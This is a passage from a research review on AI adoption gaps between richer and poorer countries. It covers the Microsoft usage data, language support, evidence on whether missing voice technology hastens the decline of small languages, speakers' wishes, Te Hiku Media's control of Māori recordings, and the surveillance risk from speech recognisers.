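Microsoft's measure of AI use has its own weaknesses. It starts with the share of people on Windows computers who visit services such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, leaving out computers used for less than 90 minutes a month. Microsoft then multiplies that share by an estimate of how many people have a computer or tablet, and adjusts for AI use on phones.

The phone adjustment assumes that people divide their AI use between phones and computers as they divide their other web use. Nobody has checked this in most poor countries, where many people have only a phone. Someone who calls an AI advice line on a basic phone would not appear in the data. Comparisons that use this measure are therefore weak evidence about voice services.

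The estimate of device access also has a floor. The team rescales the number of devices per person, d, as

access = 0.9 × (d − lowest) / (90th percentile − lowest) + 0.1

Suppose the country with the fewest devices has 2 per 100 people and the country at the 90th percentile has 80. The formula then gives a country with 5 devices per 100 people an access figure of 13%, more than twice its actual rate. The team added the floor to avoid unrealistically low results, but it may overstate AI use in the poorest countries.

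The language comparison is also limited because only 111 of the 147 economies have their own estimates. The others, mostly in Africa, share a regional average with their neighbours. The language study classifies Burkina Faso and Niger as low-resource and Nigeria, Mali and Benin as high-resource, but all five have the same figure of 8.71%. Mozambique and Angola also share a figure despite having different labels. The data therefore cannot be used to measure any effect of language within these regions.

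This is unfortunate because many of the people the argument is about live in West and Southern Africa. The shared figures also leave the data with fewer separate observations than countries, so the true confidence intervals could be wider than the published ones.

### Is the gap in AI use growing?

Misra, Zamir and colleagues found no significant change in the gap between the countries from 2024 to 2025. The adjusted difference was 1.2 points in 2024 and 2.1 in 2025, but their direct estimate of the change was only 0.08 points, with an interval from −1.21 to 2.00. That interval includes both a doubling of the 1.2-point difference and its disappearance, so one year of data is too little to settle whether the gap is widening.

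Microsoft's later reports cover more points in time but group countries by wealth and region, not language. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) compares the Global North, roughly the richer countries, with the Global South. The second-quarter figures come from *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology news site IT之家 about Microsoft's September report.

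| Period | North | South | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 points | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 points | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 points | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 points | 1.78 |

Adoption grew by 2.8 percentage points in the North and 1.3 in the South. By that measure, Microsoft's statement in its first-quarter report that adoption was growing more than twice as fast in the North is correct. Relative to each region's starting level, however, adoption grew 11% in the North and 9% in the South, and the ratio between the regions has barely changed in a year.

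A stable ratio is not good news for the South, though. In the example of two groups on the same curve, the ratio fell steadily as the later group caught up, and the number of users per non-user would grow at the same rate in both groups. From the first half of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, that number rose by about 36% in the North and 28% in the South. So far, the South is falling slightly behind the North's path rather than following it with a delay. The difference is small and the measure is uncertain, so this could easily reverse.

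Growth has also been uneven within the South. In Mongolia, Uzbekistan and Cambodia, all low-resource countries in the language study, the share of people using AI grew by at least 24% between the first half of 2025 and early 2026, compared with 20% in the North as a whole.

Microsoft attributes part of the recent growth in AI use in Asia to better performance in Asian languages. Use in South Korea rose from 30.7% in late 2025 to 37.1% in the first quarter of 2026, after OpenAI released a model that was much better in Korean. For Japan, Microsoft cites a general-knowledge test on which the gap between English and Japanese scores shrank from 20 points with GPT-3.5 Turbo to 9 with GPT-4o, though both models are now old.

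These increases fit the idea that people use AI more when it handles their language well. But the new models also improved in many other ways, and the Japanese government introduced policies to encourage AI at around the same time. Japan and South Korea are also rich and almost entirely online, so their people were well placed to benefit. If better language support raises use most in places like these, it could widen the gap between people there and speakers of languages whose support has not improved.

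### People who are already online

Language cannot be the main obstacle for someone with no internet connection. Dividing each region's AI use by its internet access (90.1% in the North and 65.7% in the South), using Microsoft's figures for early 2026, shows that about 31% of internet users in the North use AI, compared with 23% in the South. Counting only people who are online reduces the North-to-South ratio of AI use from 1.79 to 1.30.

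Misra, Wang and colleagues made the same calculation for the 15 economies with the lowest internet access among those with their own estimates. On average, 9% of the working-age population in those economies used AI, compared with 17% in the other economies. Among people online, the averages were 23% and 20%. Counting only people online raises Pakistan's figure from 10% to 33% and Zambia's from 12% to 34%. The team concludes that the main barrier in such places is access, not a lack of demand.

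That conclusion is reasonable for people already online, but they are not typical of their countries. Where only about a third of people have internet access, that third is likely to be richer, better educated and more urban than the rest. In Pakistan and Zambia, where English is an official language, people online are also more likely to know it. The next third to come online may have a much greater need for AI in Urdu or Bemba.

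Cambodia's example supports this caution. The country is richer than Pakistan and a larger share of its people are online, but only 7.5% of them use AI. Few Cambodians speak English well, and the main language, Khmer, is low-resource. The two countries differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Dividing by the rate of internet access also magnifies any error in the original measure. For Burundi, the calculation implies that 55% of people online use AI, a higher share than in Norway. That figure is almost certainly too high, because it is a regional average divided by a very low rate of internet access. The team left countries like Burundi out of the 15, but the floor in the device formula could have inflated the results for some that remained.

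### English in half a million conversations and more

To study what people did once they had access, Daepp and Slaughter analysed 686,722 conversations with Microsoft's free Bing Copilot chatbot from April to September 2024. The conversations came from 54,841 regular users in 227 countries and territories, with at most 250 users from each. They used software to identify the language of every conversation, then compared each user's main language with estimates of how many people in that user's country know English.

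In Europe and the Americas, the share of users who wrote mainly in English was generally smaller than the share of the population who could write in English. In Africa, Asia and Oceania, it tended to be larger. African languages hardly appeared.

The paper also compares how often people used each language with how well 15 language models performed in it on a test of knowledge and reasoning. Languages with an average score below about 65, even one as widely spoken as Arabic, were used less than a hundredth as often as English. Above that score, people used a language more when the models performed better in it. The average score was 64.6 for the languages of Europe and the Americas, 58.1 for those of Asia and Oceania, and 41.3 for five African languages.

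People who speak several languages may switch to English because the chatbot is better in it, but switching cannot fully explain the results for Africa and Asia. The share of users there who write in English exceeds the estimated share of the population who know it, which could not happen if users were a random sample of the population. Unless the estimates of English ability are too low, people who know English must be much more likely to use the chatbot.

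In a hypothetical country, 10% of people know English and 60% of chatbot users write in it. If everyone writes in the language they know best, the rate of chatbot use is 6 times the national average among English speakers (0.6/0.1) and 0.44 times the average among everyone else (0.4/0.9). English speakers are therefore 13.5 times as likely to be users.

Such a difference would be a large inequality within one country that a national average would hide. But it would not show that language caused the inequality. People who know English in a poor country also tend to have more money, more schooling and better phones. Some may write in English because their schoolwork is in English, regardless of how well the chatbot handles their own language.

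Schoolwork is the most common use in most of the countries, and it takes up a larger share in poorer ones. The rank correlation between income per person and the share of use for school was −0.64, where −1 would mean that the share was always higher in the poorer of any two countries. Leisure took up a larger share in richer countries, with a correlation of 0.69. Early studies of the internet, by contrast, found that disadvantaged people spent more of their time on entertainment.

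Daepp and Slaughter think it could be a sign of leapfrogging if the chatbots help students learn. Their less hopeful explanations are that students may simply be the first people in poor countries to try a chatbot, and that workers who can pay may have moved to other products. The sample leaves out anyone with fewer than five conversations, and the models of 2024 were much worse in many languages than current ones. Nobody seems to have repeated the analysis with newer data or with spoken conversations.

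### A study that could settle the question

The best opportunity for a causal study comes when a service adds a language. Daepp and Slaughter suggest treating the release of improved models as a natural experiment. Researchers would compare people whose language gained better support with people whose language did not, before and after the release.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Xiang Hui and Meng Liu studied eBay's introduction of better machine translation between English and Spanish in 2014. They estimated that it raised US exports to Spanish-speaking Latin America through the site by about 11%. They compared exports before and after the launch, and used exports to other countries to estimate what would have happened without it.

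Researchers could survey households, including those that never call, before and after a voice line for farming advice adds a language. In the invented figures below, each percentage is the share of households that got useful advice and acted on it.

| Region and group | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language added, poorer households | 20% | 32% | +12 |
| Language added, richer households | 40% | 48% | +8 |
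| Language not added, poorer households | 20% | 24% | +4 |
| Language not added, richer households | 40% | 46% | +6 |

The effect on each group is the group's change where the service added the language minus its change where the service did not. That is 12 − 4 = 8 points for poorer households and 8 − 6 = 2 points for richer ones, so adding the language would have reduced the difference between rich and poor by 6 points. If the effect had been 2 points for poorer households and 8 for richer ones, the difference would have grown by 6 points.

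Researchers can compare regions whose languages were added with other regions, but the comparison works only if both would otherwise have changed at the same rate. Companies tend to add languages whose speakers are becoming better customers, so those regions may have been improving anyway. Researchers can check several years of earlier data for such a trend. A better solution is for companies to choose at random which languages to add first.

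A large survey would not make up for a small number of languages. Everyone who speaks a language gets the new service at once, so the study has only as many independent cases as it has languages. With six languages, there are 20 ways to choose the three that get the service first. If adding a language had no effect, those three would still show the three largest improvements by chance one time in 20. A study with fewer than six languages therefore could not meet the usual 5% standard this way, however clear its results.

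Researchers could get more cases by randomly choosing which villages within a language area hear about the line. That would measure the effect of the whole service, including the advice. To isolate the effect of language, they would need to give identical advice to some people in their first language and to others in their second, a comparison the Mali trial lacked. The villages would have to be far enough apart that farmers did not pass the advice on, as farmers in the Gujarat trial seem to have done.

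To find out whether inequality keeps growing, researchers would also have to follow the same households for several harvests and record their income as well as their calls. An operator has a reason to cooperate only if it can delay some languages, but most operators add languages slowly anyway. Randomising the order would inconvenience them little, provided they agreed to it before choosing the next language.

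## Does missing voice technology speed the decline of small languages?

Missing voice technology could plausibly speed the decline of some small languages, but there is little direct evidence that it does. A study of 724 Icelandic children found that English on screens had at most small effects on their Icelandic. A worldwide comparison of endangered languages links decline to schooling and roads but did not include technology among the possible causes. Poor machine translation also appears to be damaging the small amount of online text that some languages have.

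### From a smart speaker to a lost language

When a community gradually gives up its own language for a more dominant one, linguists call the process language shift. Suppose a family in Taiwan speaks Hakka, a minority language, and buys a smart speaker that understands only Mandarin. The argument that the device contributes to language shift runs as follows:

1. The children speak Mandarin to the device because it cannot answer in Hakka.
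2. As the family uses it for more things, such as music, homework and messages, Hakka has fewer uses.
3. The children come to associate Mandarin with everything new and Hakka with their grandparents.
4. They speak Hakka less to each other, and later speak Mandarin to their own children.

The children will almost certainly speak Mandarin to the device, but whether they will then speak it to people is much less certain. Bilingual children often use one language at school and another at home, and they could treat a smart speaker as one more setting for Mandarin. *Digital linguistic sovereignty and Kazakh language policy in the digital environment* notes that digital technology can make languages compete but can also let each keep its own role.

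Chang (2026), in *From Algorithmic Marginalization to AI-Mediated Re-Centering*, applies a narrower version of the argument to Hakka. Bilingual people switch languages for many reasons, so Chang attributes to the technology only the extra switching by people who would rather have continued in Hakka. Chang proposes this for others to test and has no data on it.

Cunningham and colleagues describe a cycle in speech recognition in which poor results drive users away and leave developers with less data. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* asserts that online text has the same kind of cycle, but acknowledges that it has no data over time and so can't show that this happens.

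The paper's figures suggest that a language can stay strong without much digital support, at least for a while. About 2,000 of the 7,613 languages it covers are in the stronger half for everyday use but the weaker half for online presence. The paper describes them as languages with millions of speakers, which can't be true of most of them, since only about 400 languages have at least one million. Their strength offers only limited reassurance, because language shift takes generations and most of their speakers have had smartphones for less than a generation.

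### Kornai's forecast of "digital language death"

The best-known forecast in this field predates smart speakers. Kornai (2013), in *Digital Language Death*, began with three signs that linguists use to recognise a dying language. Other languages take over whole areas of life such as trade, young people lose respect for the language, and they learn only a simplified form of it. Kornai looked for digital equivalents and sorted 8,426 languages into four classes:

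- thriving, with large communities of native and foreign users online, such as English and Korean
- vital, with native speakers who actively use the language online
- heritage, with online archives but no native speakers communicating digitally, such as Sanskrit
- still, with no detectable digital use

Kornai chose clear examples of each class and trained a statistical model to tell them apart, then used it to classify the remaining languages. The model used features such as the number of speakers, the quality of the language's Wikipedia, and whether it had a spell-checker. He repeated this hundreds of times with different examples, and each time the model classified about 8,000 languages as heritage or still. He expected about 250 languages to survive digitally, or 420 on a generous count, which is 5% of the total. His follow-up, *A New Method of Language Vitality Assessment*, lowered the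 estimate to perhaps 200.

Kornai's data all came from 2012 and 2013, so he observed that languages were absent online but not that they were dying there. The best predictor of a language's digital class was the conventional rating of its health, which depends largely on whether children still learn it. This link could exist because digital absence weakens languages, because weak languages attract little software, or because poverty and politics cause both.

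Software has since spread much further than Kornai's forecast might suggest. He did not survey speech recognition, but thought that languages without it might acquire it within a hundred years. Twelve years later, Meta released speech recognisers for 1,600 languages, though many of the recognisers are inaccurate. That is nearly four times his generous count of surviving languages. Wikipedia had fewer than 270 language editions when he wrote and now has over 340, according to MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (2025).

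But Kornai forecast whether native speakers would communicate digitally in their language, which software alone doesn't determine. He also had no data on mobile phone use. His model classed Kanuri, which has nearly four million speakers around Lake Chad, as "still", and would have done so even if they texted each other in Kanuri every day. A proper test would need a count of private messages and calls by language, as Kornai proposed.

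One of Kornai's examples suggests that people may abandon a language online even when it has good support. Norwegian has two official written forms, and about seven people use Bokmål for each person who uses Nynorsk. Nynorsk had official status, a large Wikipedia and prosperous users with fast internet connections. Yet Kornai found 62 times as many words of Bokmål as of Nynorsk on Norwegian websites. On these figures, Nynorsk users wrote about a ninth as much per person in their own form as Bokmål users did in theirs. Some presumably chose Bokmål to reach more readers, and better software would not change that.

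### English on screens and Icelandic children

Iceland is a useful place to study whether English-speaking devices harm a small language. Many children there start using phones and tablets by the age of two. When researchers studied these children, Alexa and Google Home did not speak Icelandic, and most families that owned one set it to English. Katrín Jakobsdóttir, a former prime minister, has warned that AI and the spread of English could wipe out Icelandic in as little as a generation.

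Sigríður Sigurjónsdóttir and Eiríkur Rögnvaldsson of the University of Iceland led a project from 2016 to 2019 to find out whether such fears were justified. Sigurjónsdóttir describes the children's part in a chapter of *Frændafundur 11* (Jónsson and Árnadóttir, 2023). The team surveyed a random sample of 1,500 children aged 3 to 12 and received 724 responses, mostly completed by parents. They then tested 106 of these children in person, choosing children with low, average and high exposure to English. Parents estimated how long their child spent on each activity and in which language. The children took vocabulary and grammar tests, and the researchers recorded samples of their speech.

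*Contact without Contact* (Sigurjónsdóttir, Nowenstein and colleagues, 2020) reports that English made up an average of 14% of the language that children in the study heard and used in a typical day, with a range from none to 52%. That was about 90 minutes of English, compared with more than eight and a half hours of Icelandic. The study also found that more English did not mean less Icelandic. Parents who gave high figures for one language tended to give high figures for the other, though some may have overestimated both.

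| What the team measured | What they found |
|---|---|
| Icelandic vocabulary (survey) | Slightly smaller with more use of smart devices in any language; no link with English |
| Icelandic vocabulary (in person) | No link with English |
| Icelandic grammar (in person) | Less standard use of the subjunctive with more English on screens; no link for other features |
| Recorded Icelandic speech | Shorter utterances and fewer different words with more English |
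| English vocabulary | Larger with more English |

The link between device use and Icelandic vocabulary was weak. Age, gender, parents' education, place of residence, device use and exposure to English together explained only about 3% of the variation in the survey, and parents' education mattered more than device use. The team tested so many aspects of grammar that the result for the subjunctive could be due to chance. Sigurjónsdóttir and Nowenstein (2021) conclude in *Language acquisition in the digital age* that English on screens mainly improved the children's English without harming their Icelandic.

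The results for older children give more reason for concern. Overall, children who knew more English words also knew more Icelandic ones, but this link weakened with age and may eventually reverse. The study took place at one point in time, so it can't show how individual children changed as they grew up.

The finding may not apply to a language like Hakka. Icelandic is the main language of Iceland's schools, government and homes, so children hear it all day even if their devices use English. A child who hears Mandarin at school already hears less Hakka, so losing more of that time to devices could matter more. The Icelandic children also mostly watched and listened to English, whereas they would have to speak it to a voice assistant. The team did not measure the effect of voice assistants separately, and they finished testing in 2019, before chatbots could hold a fluent spoken conversation.

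The evidence on prestige fits the argument about devices better. Many of the children associated Icelandic with school assignments and correct grammar, and English with entertainment, travel and technology. Among those aged 10 to 12, 29% agreed that they used English when playing with friends. Teenagers and young adults viewed Icelandic more negatively than older people did, though some may change their minds as they age. Even so, the project's summary on the MoLiCoDiLaCo website describes the position of Icelandic as strong.

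English can also displace a language other than the speakers' own. In a small survey in the Faroe Islands, adults under about 40 used more English than Danish each day, while older adults did the opposite. People still mostly spoke Faroese.

In Iceland, some of the concern has moved from devices to conversations between native speakers and immigrants, according to *Perceived threats to the future of Icelandic* (Nowenstein and Sigurjónsdóttir, 2024). For *Adolescent language outcomes in a complex trilingual context*, Thordardottir (2021) tested 50 teenagers in Reykjavik, 23 of whom had learned Icelandic as a second language. Icelandic had become the strongest language for only a minority of those 23, and some knew more English than Icelandic after over six years in the country. Devices may contribute indirectly, because young people who learn English from the internet can then use it with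 each other.

### Schooling, roads and migration

*Global predictors of language endangerment and the future of linguistic diversity* (Bromham, Dinnage and colleagues, 2021) compared 6,511 languages to find out what the endangered ones have in common. It tested 51 possible predictors and adjusted for related and neighbouring languages tending to share the same conditions. Its best model explained 34% of the variation in endangerment.

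Languages with few speakers were the most likely to be endangered. Endangerment was also higher in areas with more roads and in countries where people spend more years in school. Roads take villagers to jobs in towns and bring outsiders into villages, and many schools teach only in a dominant language. But languages that border many others were less endangered on average. Regular contact with another language, whether through neighbours or perhaps through a device, is therefore not necessarily harmful.

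Migration and family decisions also affect language decline. *Language Shift or Maintenance* (2025), a study of Tibetans in Saudi Arabia, cites research showing that children tend to shift languages more readily than older people, and mentions Armenians in Jordan, who use Arabic for most purposes. Parents can speed up this shift by speaking the language they think will help their children at school and work. If an AI tutor works only in Mandarin, Hakka-speaking parents have one more reason to choose Mandarin, even if their children never speak to a device at home.

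None of the 51 predictors in Bromham and colleagues' model measured phones, television or the internet, so the model can't rule out an effect of technology. Some of the link between roads and endangerment could be due to the electricity and phone signals that often arrive with roads. But missing voice technology is unlikely to have been a main cause so far, for two reasons. First, about 37% of the languages were already losing speakers or had none left, and most of that decline began long before Amazon launched Alexa in 2014. Second, according to a later review, *Language endangerment*, national income does not predict endangerment once other factors are taken into account, although it does predict how much research goes into technology for a language. Australia and the United States, for example, are rich and have lost many of their languages.

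Even a small additional effect could matter, because losses add up over generations. Suppose 95% of children in each generation learn their parents' language. After four generations, 0.95⁴, or 81%, of the descendants speak it. If English-speaking devices lower the rate to 90%, only 66% do. In a community where just half of the children learn the language, 6% speak it after four generations, and the same five-point drop reduces that to 4%. With these hypothetical figures, devices would reduce the number of speakers most where parents still pass the language on reliably.

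An experiment could test whether voice technology affects children's language use. Researchers could give smart speakers to bilingual families, randomly set half of the devices to the home language and half to the dominant one, and compare which language the children speak to their relatives a year later. This would only work for a language that already has good speech recognition and a good synthetic voice.

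### Bad machine text and speech

Technology that supports a small language badly may also harm it. Volunteers who work on Wikipedia in four African languages told MIT Technology Review that they estimated 40% to 60% of the articles in their editions were uncorrected machine translations.

Wikipedia had automatically generated filler before today's AI. In 2013, the edition in Volapük, an invented language, ranked 37th by number of articles, mostly because a program had generated entries on villages and other places. It ranked 163rd when Kornai measured only pages with a reasonable amount of text.

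Machine translation can do more damage than missing voice technology because readers and developers may mistake its output for human writing. A thousand bad Wikipedia articles would hardly matter among the seven million in English, but they could be most of what exists online in a small language. Developers often train language models on Wikipedia, so new models can learn from these translation errors.

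Some evidence supports parts of this process. Chang cites experiments in which models trained repeatedly on machine-written text produced a narrower range of words and sentence structures. In another study, AI rewrote more than 880,000 texts, keeping the main content but removing some of the variation in style and the clues to the writer's identity. Neither result shows that people speak or write a minority language differently because of AI.

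Learners are probably most at risk. An English learner can check a strange phrase against millions of good sentences, but someone learning an endangered language online may have nothing to check it against and could learn a machine's invented word as a real one.

A shared standard can help schools and publishers, but Kornai points out that spell-checkers impose one at the expense of dialects. A widely used synthetic voice could do the same to local accents. It usually has a single accent, and in a community with few fluent speakers left, children might hear it more often than any living person's voice.

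A poor speech recogniser mainly harms the person using it, but a poor translator or synthetic voice also adds mistakes to what other people read and hear. Publishers could limit the damage by having a fluent speaker check the output and by labelling anything unchecked, so that developers can leave it out of training data and learners know not to copy it.

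## Do speakers want this technology, and who should control their recordings?

Surveys suggest that many speakers of unsupported languages want voice technology, but these surveys have mostly reached people who also speak a larger language. The linguist Steven Bird argues that small communities often use a shared language for services and want other things for their own language. Openly released recordings let any small developer build a tool, but large companies can profit from them without giving anything back, and governments can use them to monitor calls. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, has built an accurate speech recogniser while deciding for itself who may use it.

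### Bird's criticism of technology for every language

In 2019 the organisers of a UNESCO conference in Paris, Language Technologies for All, warned that languages without language technology would be "less and less used". Lorna Williams, of the Lil'wat First Nation in Canada, told the 300 attendees that the task was to work out how to speak, teach and maintain Indigenous languages "from our ways". In *Decolonising Speech and Language Technology*, Bird (2020) sided with her, although he had spent much of his career building archives and apps for endangered languages.

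Bird changed his mind while living in an Aboriginal community in Arnhem Land, in northern Australia. He came to think that collecting a language as data alienates its speakers and does nothing about the injustices that endanger it. He also saw little evidence that 25 years of recording endangered languages had helped save them.

In *Multiword Expressions and the Low-Resource Scenario*, Bird (2022) points out that many Indigenous communities use one language to pass on local knowledge and another, shared language to deal with employers, schools and clinics. A health line in the local language would then duplicate something people already do in the shared one. Bird recalls finding no obvious role for speech recognition in the community where he worked. He turned instead to language projects that interested local elders, and worked under their authority.

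In *Local Languages, Third Spaces, and other High-Resource Scenarios*, Bird (2022) describes how a tsunami warning could reach people without any software in their own language. A machine translates the warning from French into English. Someone who knows English well repeats it in Aboriginal English, which people from different communities use with each other, and bilingual listeners explain it in the local languages. These go-betweens can also point out bad advice. Officials once told Aboriginal people in overcrowded houses to "stand apart from each other", when "stay in your family groups" would have made more sense.

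For people reporting an emergency themselves, the obstacle may be software that doesn't understand their kind of English. Bird therefore favours better support for contact languages, which communities share and which include regional forms of English. Hutchinson, Rodríguez Louro and colleagues are working on a speech recogniser for one of these, Aboriginal English (*Designing Speech Technologies for Australian Aboriginal English*, 2025). Most Indigenous Australians speak it, while most of the country's 400 or more ancestral languages are extinct or critically endangered. The team argues that people should be able to use whichever of their languages they prefer.

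Bird doesn't object to speech recognition in languages such as Zulu and Irish, whose communities want the technology and have an established way of writing. He quotes a researcher who calls it ridiculous to use the label "low-resource" for both Tamil, with 75 million speakers, and Cree, with 75,000. *Not always about you* (2022) also asks developers to treat endangered Indigenous languages differently from larger languages with little data. Bird's criticism therefore applies to most of the world's languages but to a much smaller share of its people.

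### Replies from builders and from speakers of one language

The chain in Bird's tsunami example depends on a bilingual person being available at the right moment. That is plausible for a warning that concerns everyone, but less so for a question about contraception or debt, which a caller may not want a neighbour to hear. The chain also depends on enough people knowing the shared language. In the parts of Mozambique where few women understand Portuguese, a better Portuguese recogniser would not help most of them.

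*Kreyòl-MT* (2024), which describes a translation project for Creole languages, predicts that the project will be most useful to people who speak only a Creole. Many of them read little, so they might gain more from speech translation than from text translation. The paper acknowledges that many other Creole speakers can already use tools in a second language. *The AI That Still Does Not Know How to Listen* (González Senosiain, 2026) reports that a speaker at a conference in Accra in September 2026 similarly described language technology in Ghana as "a voice problem" rather than a text problem.

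Keren and colleagues at Meta respond to the ethical objection by arguing that fear of doing harm has kept researchers away from small languages, and that leaving a language unsupported is also a decision with consequences for its speakers.

Masakhane is a network of African researchers founded in 2019. Its members build translation and speech tools for African languages that many of them speak, and they recruit other speakers to write, translate and check the data. Hutchinson and colleagues name it as one model of community-led work. This meets Bird's objection to outsiders deciding what communities need, but a university researcher in Lagos may still want different things from a farmer who shares her language, so researchers have to ask the farmer too.

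### What surveys of speakers found

For *What a Creole Wants, What a Creole Needs*, Lent, Ogueji and colleagues (2022) surveyed 37 speakers of Creole languages and interviewed experts. The technology speakers wanted varied widely between communities, but speech recognition and synthesis were the most popular tools overall. People highly proficient in the local prestige language were less interested in technology for their Creole, which fits Bird's argument.

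*What Do Dialect Speakers Want?* (Blaschke, Purschke and colleagues, 2024) reports 327 complete survey responses from speakers of German dialects and related regional languages, mostly in Germany. *What Do Indonesians Really Need from Language Technology?* (Al Kautsar, Susanto and colleagues, 2025) reports 811 valid responses from speakers of 70 Indonesian languages.

| Survey | Respondents | Most popular | Least popular or most disputed |
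|---|---|---|---|
| Lent and colleagues | 37 Creole speakers | Speech recognition and synthesis | Spellcheckers |
| Blaschke and colleagues | 327 German dialect speakers | Voice assistants that understand dialect (71% in favour) | Spellcheckers (59% against) |
| Al Kautsar and colleagues | 811 Indonesians | Search tools (score 0.86) | Digital assistants (score 0.66) |

Many German respondents cared more about software understanding their dialect than speaking it. Only 48% thought an assistant that replied in dialect would be useful. Some worried that it would get their variety wrong, and 65% opposed a standard spelling. A developer could therefore satisfy many of them with a dialect recogniser and a standard German voice. That wouldn't work for someone who doesn't understand the standard language.

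In Switzerland, where dialect has high prestige, 87% of the 46 respondents wanted an assistant that understood it. In the whole sample, 31% said they would use their dialect more if suitable tools existed. This gives some support to the idea that technology affects language use, though people often mispredict their own behavior.

The Indonesian scores need some interpretation. Respondents rated each tool on a four-point scale, and the team calculated

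score = (3 × very important + 2 × important + 1 × not very important) / (3 × all answers)

where each phrase stands for the number of people who chose it. If everyone had answered "important", the score would be 0.67. Digital assistants came last with 0.66 and speech recognition scored 0.68, so people on average considered both important, only less so than search.

Speakers of endangered languages rated speech recognition at about 0.73, compared with 0.66 among speakers of stable languages. The 17 speakers of nearly extinct languages rated it at only 0.49. This could mean people stop seeing a use for the technology once few others speak their language, but 17 people are too few to tell.

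This evidence doesn't show what people who would gain the most from a voice line want. About 83% of the Indonesian respondents had a university-level education, and the team recruited respondents through professional networks that included language teachers and journalists. The German survey spread through social media and dialect societies, and over a third of its respondents were active in preserving their dialect. Excluding them barely changed the ranking of tools. But both surveys were online questionnaires, which people who can't read would need help to fill in.

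Answers also vary with familiarity. Indonesians who didn't know speech recognition scored it 0.56, and those who did scored it 0.71. Perhaps people value the technology after trying it, or perhaps those who need it have already found out about it. In some places, a questionnaire is the wrong method. Hutchinson and colleagues note that Aboriginal people often find direct questions awkward or offensive, and sometimes answer "yes" to outsiders out of politeness. They recommend "yarning", a group conversation built on stories. Another way to find out what speakers want is to offer a working service in their language alongside one in the shared language and see which one people call again.

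### How Te Hiku Media gathered its recordings

Te Hiku Media is a charity that belongs to five Māori tribes, or iwi, in the far north of New Zealand, according to RNZ, the country's public broadcaster. It has been part of a network of tribal radio stations since 1990. By 2017 it had digitised thousands of hours of songs, speeches and interviews with native speakers, but transcribing them by hand was slow and expensive, as The IBR's *Teaching the machines to speak* recounts. With a grant and the help of a local data company, Te Hiku set out to build a speech recogniser to transcribe the recordings.

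Te Hiku's team first recorded elders, because their voices resembled those in the archive. It soon needed more speech than they could provide, and also wanted recordings of children, middle-aged people and learners. Te Hiku then ran a public campaign called Kōrero Māori, "speak Māori". NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language* reports that in ten days more than 2,500 people signed up and read over 200,000 phrases, producing over 300 hours of labelled speech, or about seven minutes per person.

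Telkom University's *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026) reports that the recogniser is 92% accurate in Māori and 82% accurate when people mix Māori and English. If accuracy here means 100% minus the word error rate, both error rates are below the 20% threshold for practical use that Bhogale and colleagues mention. Few of the African languages in the tests of open models did as well, though those tests used different kinds of speech.

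Public money and outside experts helped Te Hiku. A government science fund is paying for Papa Reo, Te Hiku's wider language-technology project, for seven years from 2020. Scoop lists Mozilla's machine-learning group and researchers from Cambridge and Oxford among the partners. Most language communities would struggle to get this funding and expertise, even if they had a radio archive and thousands of willing volunteers.

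### Why Te Hiku keeps control

Volunteers recorded their voices for Te Hiku under its Kaitiakitanga ("guardianship") licence, which commits Te Hiku to using the data only for the benefit of Māori people. Releasing the recordings for anyone to use would break that commitment, because nobody could hold later users to it.

Partly because New Zealand schools once punished children for speaking Māori, Te Hiku doesn't want foreign companies to take the language from the people who kept it alive and then sell it back to them. It turned down Lionbridge, an American firm that wanted to buy Māori recordings. Te Hiku's article *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* treats guardianship, data sovereignty and Māori self-determination as inseparable.

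A third concern is quality. Peter-Lucas Jones, Te Hiku's chief executive, told NZ Herald (2024) that companies such as Google accept much poorer Māori pronunciation, and that no proficient speakers help make their tools. A company with free access to good recordings might pronounce Māori better, but it alone would still decide when a voice was good enough.

The licence differs from an ordinary open one because it names guardians and forbids certain uses. For Kaituhi, its online transcription tool, Te Hiku Media sets these terms:

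- Te Hiku remains the guardian of the tool.
- People who upload recordings remain the guardians of those recordings, and decide who else in their organisation may use them.
- Nobody may use the tool to build Māori datasets or language models.

Without the ban on building datasets, a company could run thousands of hours of Māori radio through Kaituhi and train its own recogniser on the transcripts. It would gain much of the value of Te Hiku's data without access to the original recordings. Outsiders can still work with Te Hiku, but the licence covers every such partnership, according to ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency.

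Te Hiku's licence can't stop companies from building voice technology for Māori. OpenAI's Whisper, for example, already covers the language. Te Hiku can refuse access to its own recordings, but not to what Māori speakers have put online.

In a newer project, Keegan, a university researcher, helped create a synthetic Māori voice but has not released it publicly. He is discussing it with three iwi because he thinks they, rather than the university, should be its guardians. A New Zealand company has donated hosting and computing power for a year. After that, someone will have to pay to keep the voice running. If it had been released openly, its users would have paid those costs themselves.

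### Who gains from open recordings

The speaker in Accra presented a project that had 16 hours of audio, while Whisper was trained on roughly 680,000 hours. The project releases its recordings, texts and translations openly so that the next team doesn't have to collect them again.

Large companies can use open recordings too, and they are better placed to make money from them. They could be charged a fee, but a company has no financial reason to pay more for an existing collection than it would cost to record one of the same size and quality. At the price of the Hausa recordings, 200 hours would cost $69,000, so a fee shared among 200 speakers who recorded an hour each would come to at most $345 per person.

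A community of a thousand people has a stronger bargaining position in one respect, because a company can't easily find other speakers. But the company would have few customers there and may leave. Speakers of small languages are therefore unlikely to earn much from their recordings under any licence. Being able to refuse a use, or to insist on a say in how a tool works, may matter more to them than the fee.

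### Eavesdropping with an imperfect recogniser

Governments that listen to phone calls need people who understand the language, which limits how many calls they can monitor. Speech recognition lets them monitor many more. Keren and colleagues acknowledge that others could use their models for surveillance or for moderation that communities don't want. Intelligence agencies are known to be interested in small languages. Meta's training data included 17 sets of recordings from Babel, a programme run by the research arm of the American intelligence agencies, which aimed to make speech in new languages searchable by keyword.

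A recogniser can be too inaccurate for a health line and still be useful for eavesdropping. Suppose it misses 40% of words, and someone says the name of a banned party five times in one call. If each miss is independent, the chance that the software catches the name at least once is

1 − 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.99

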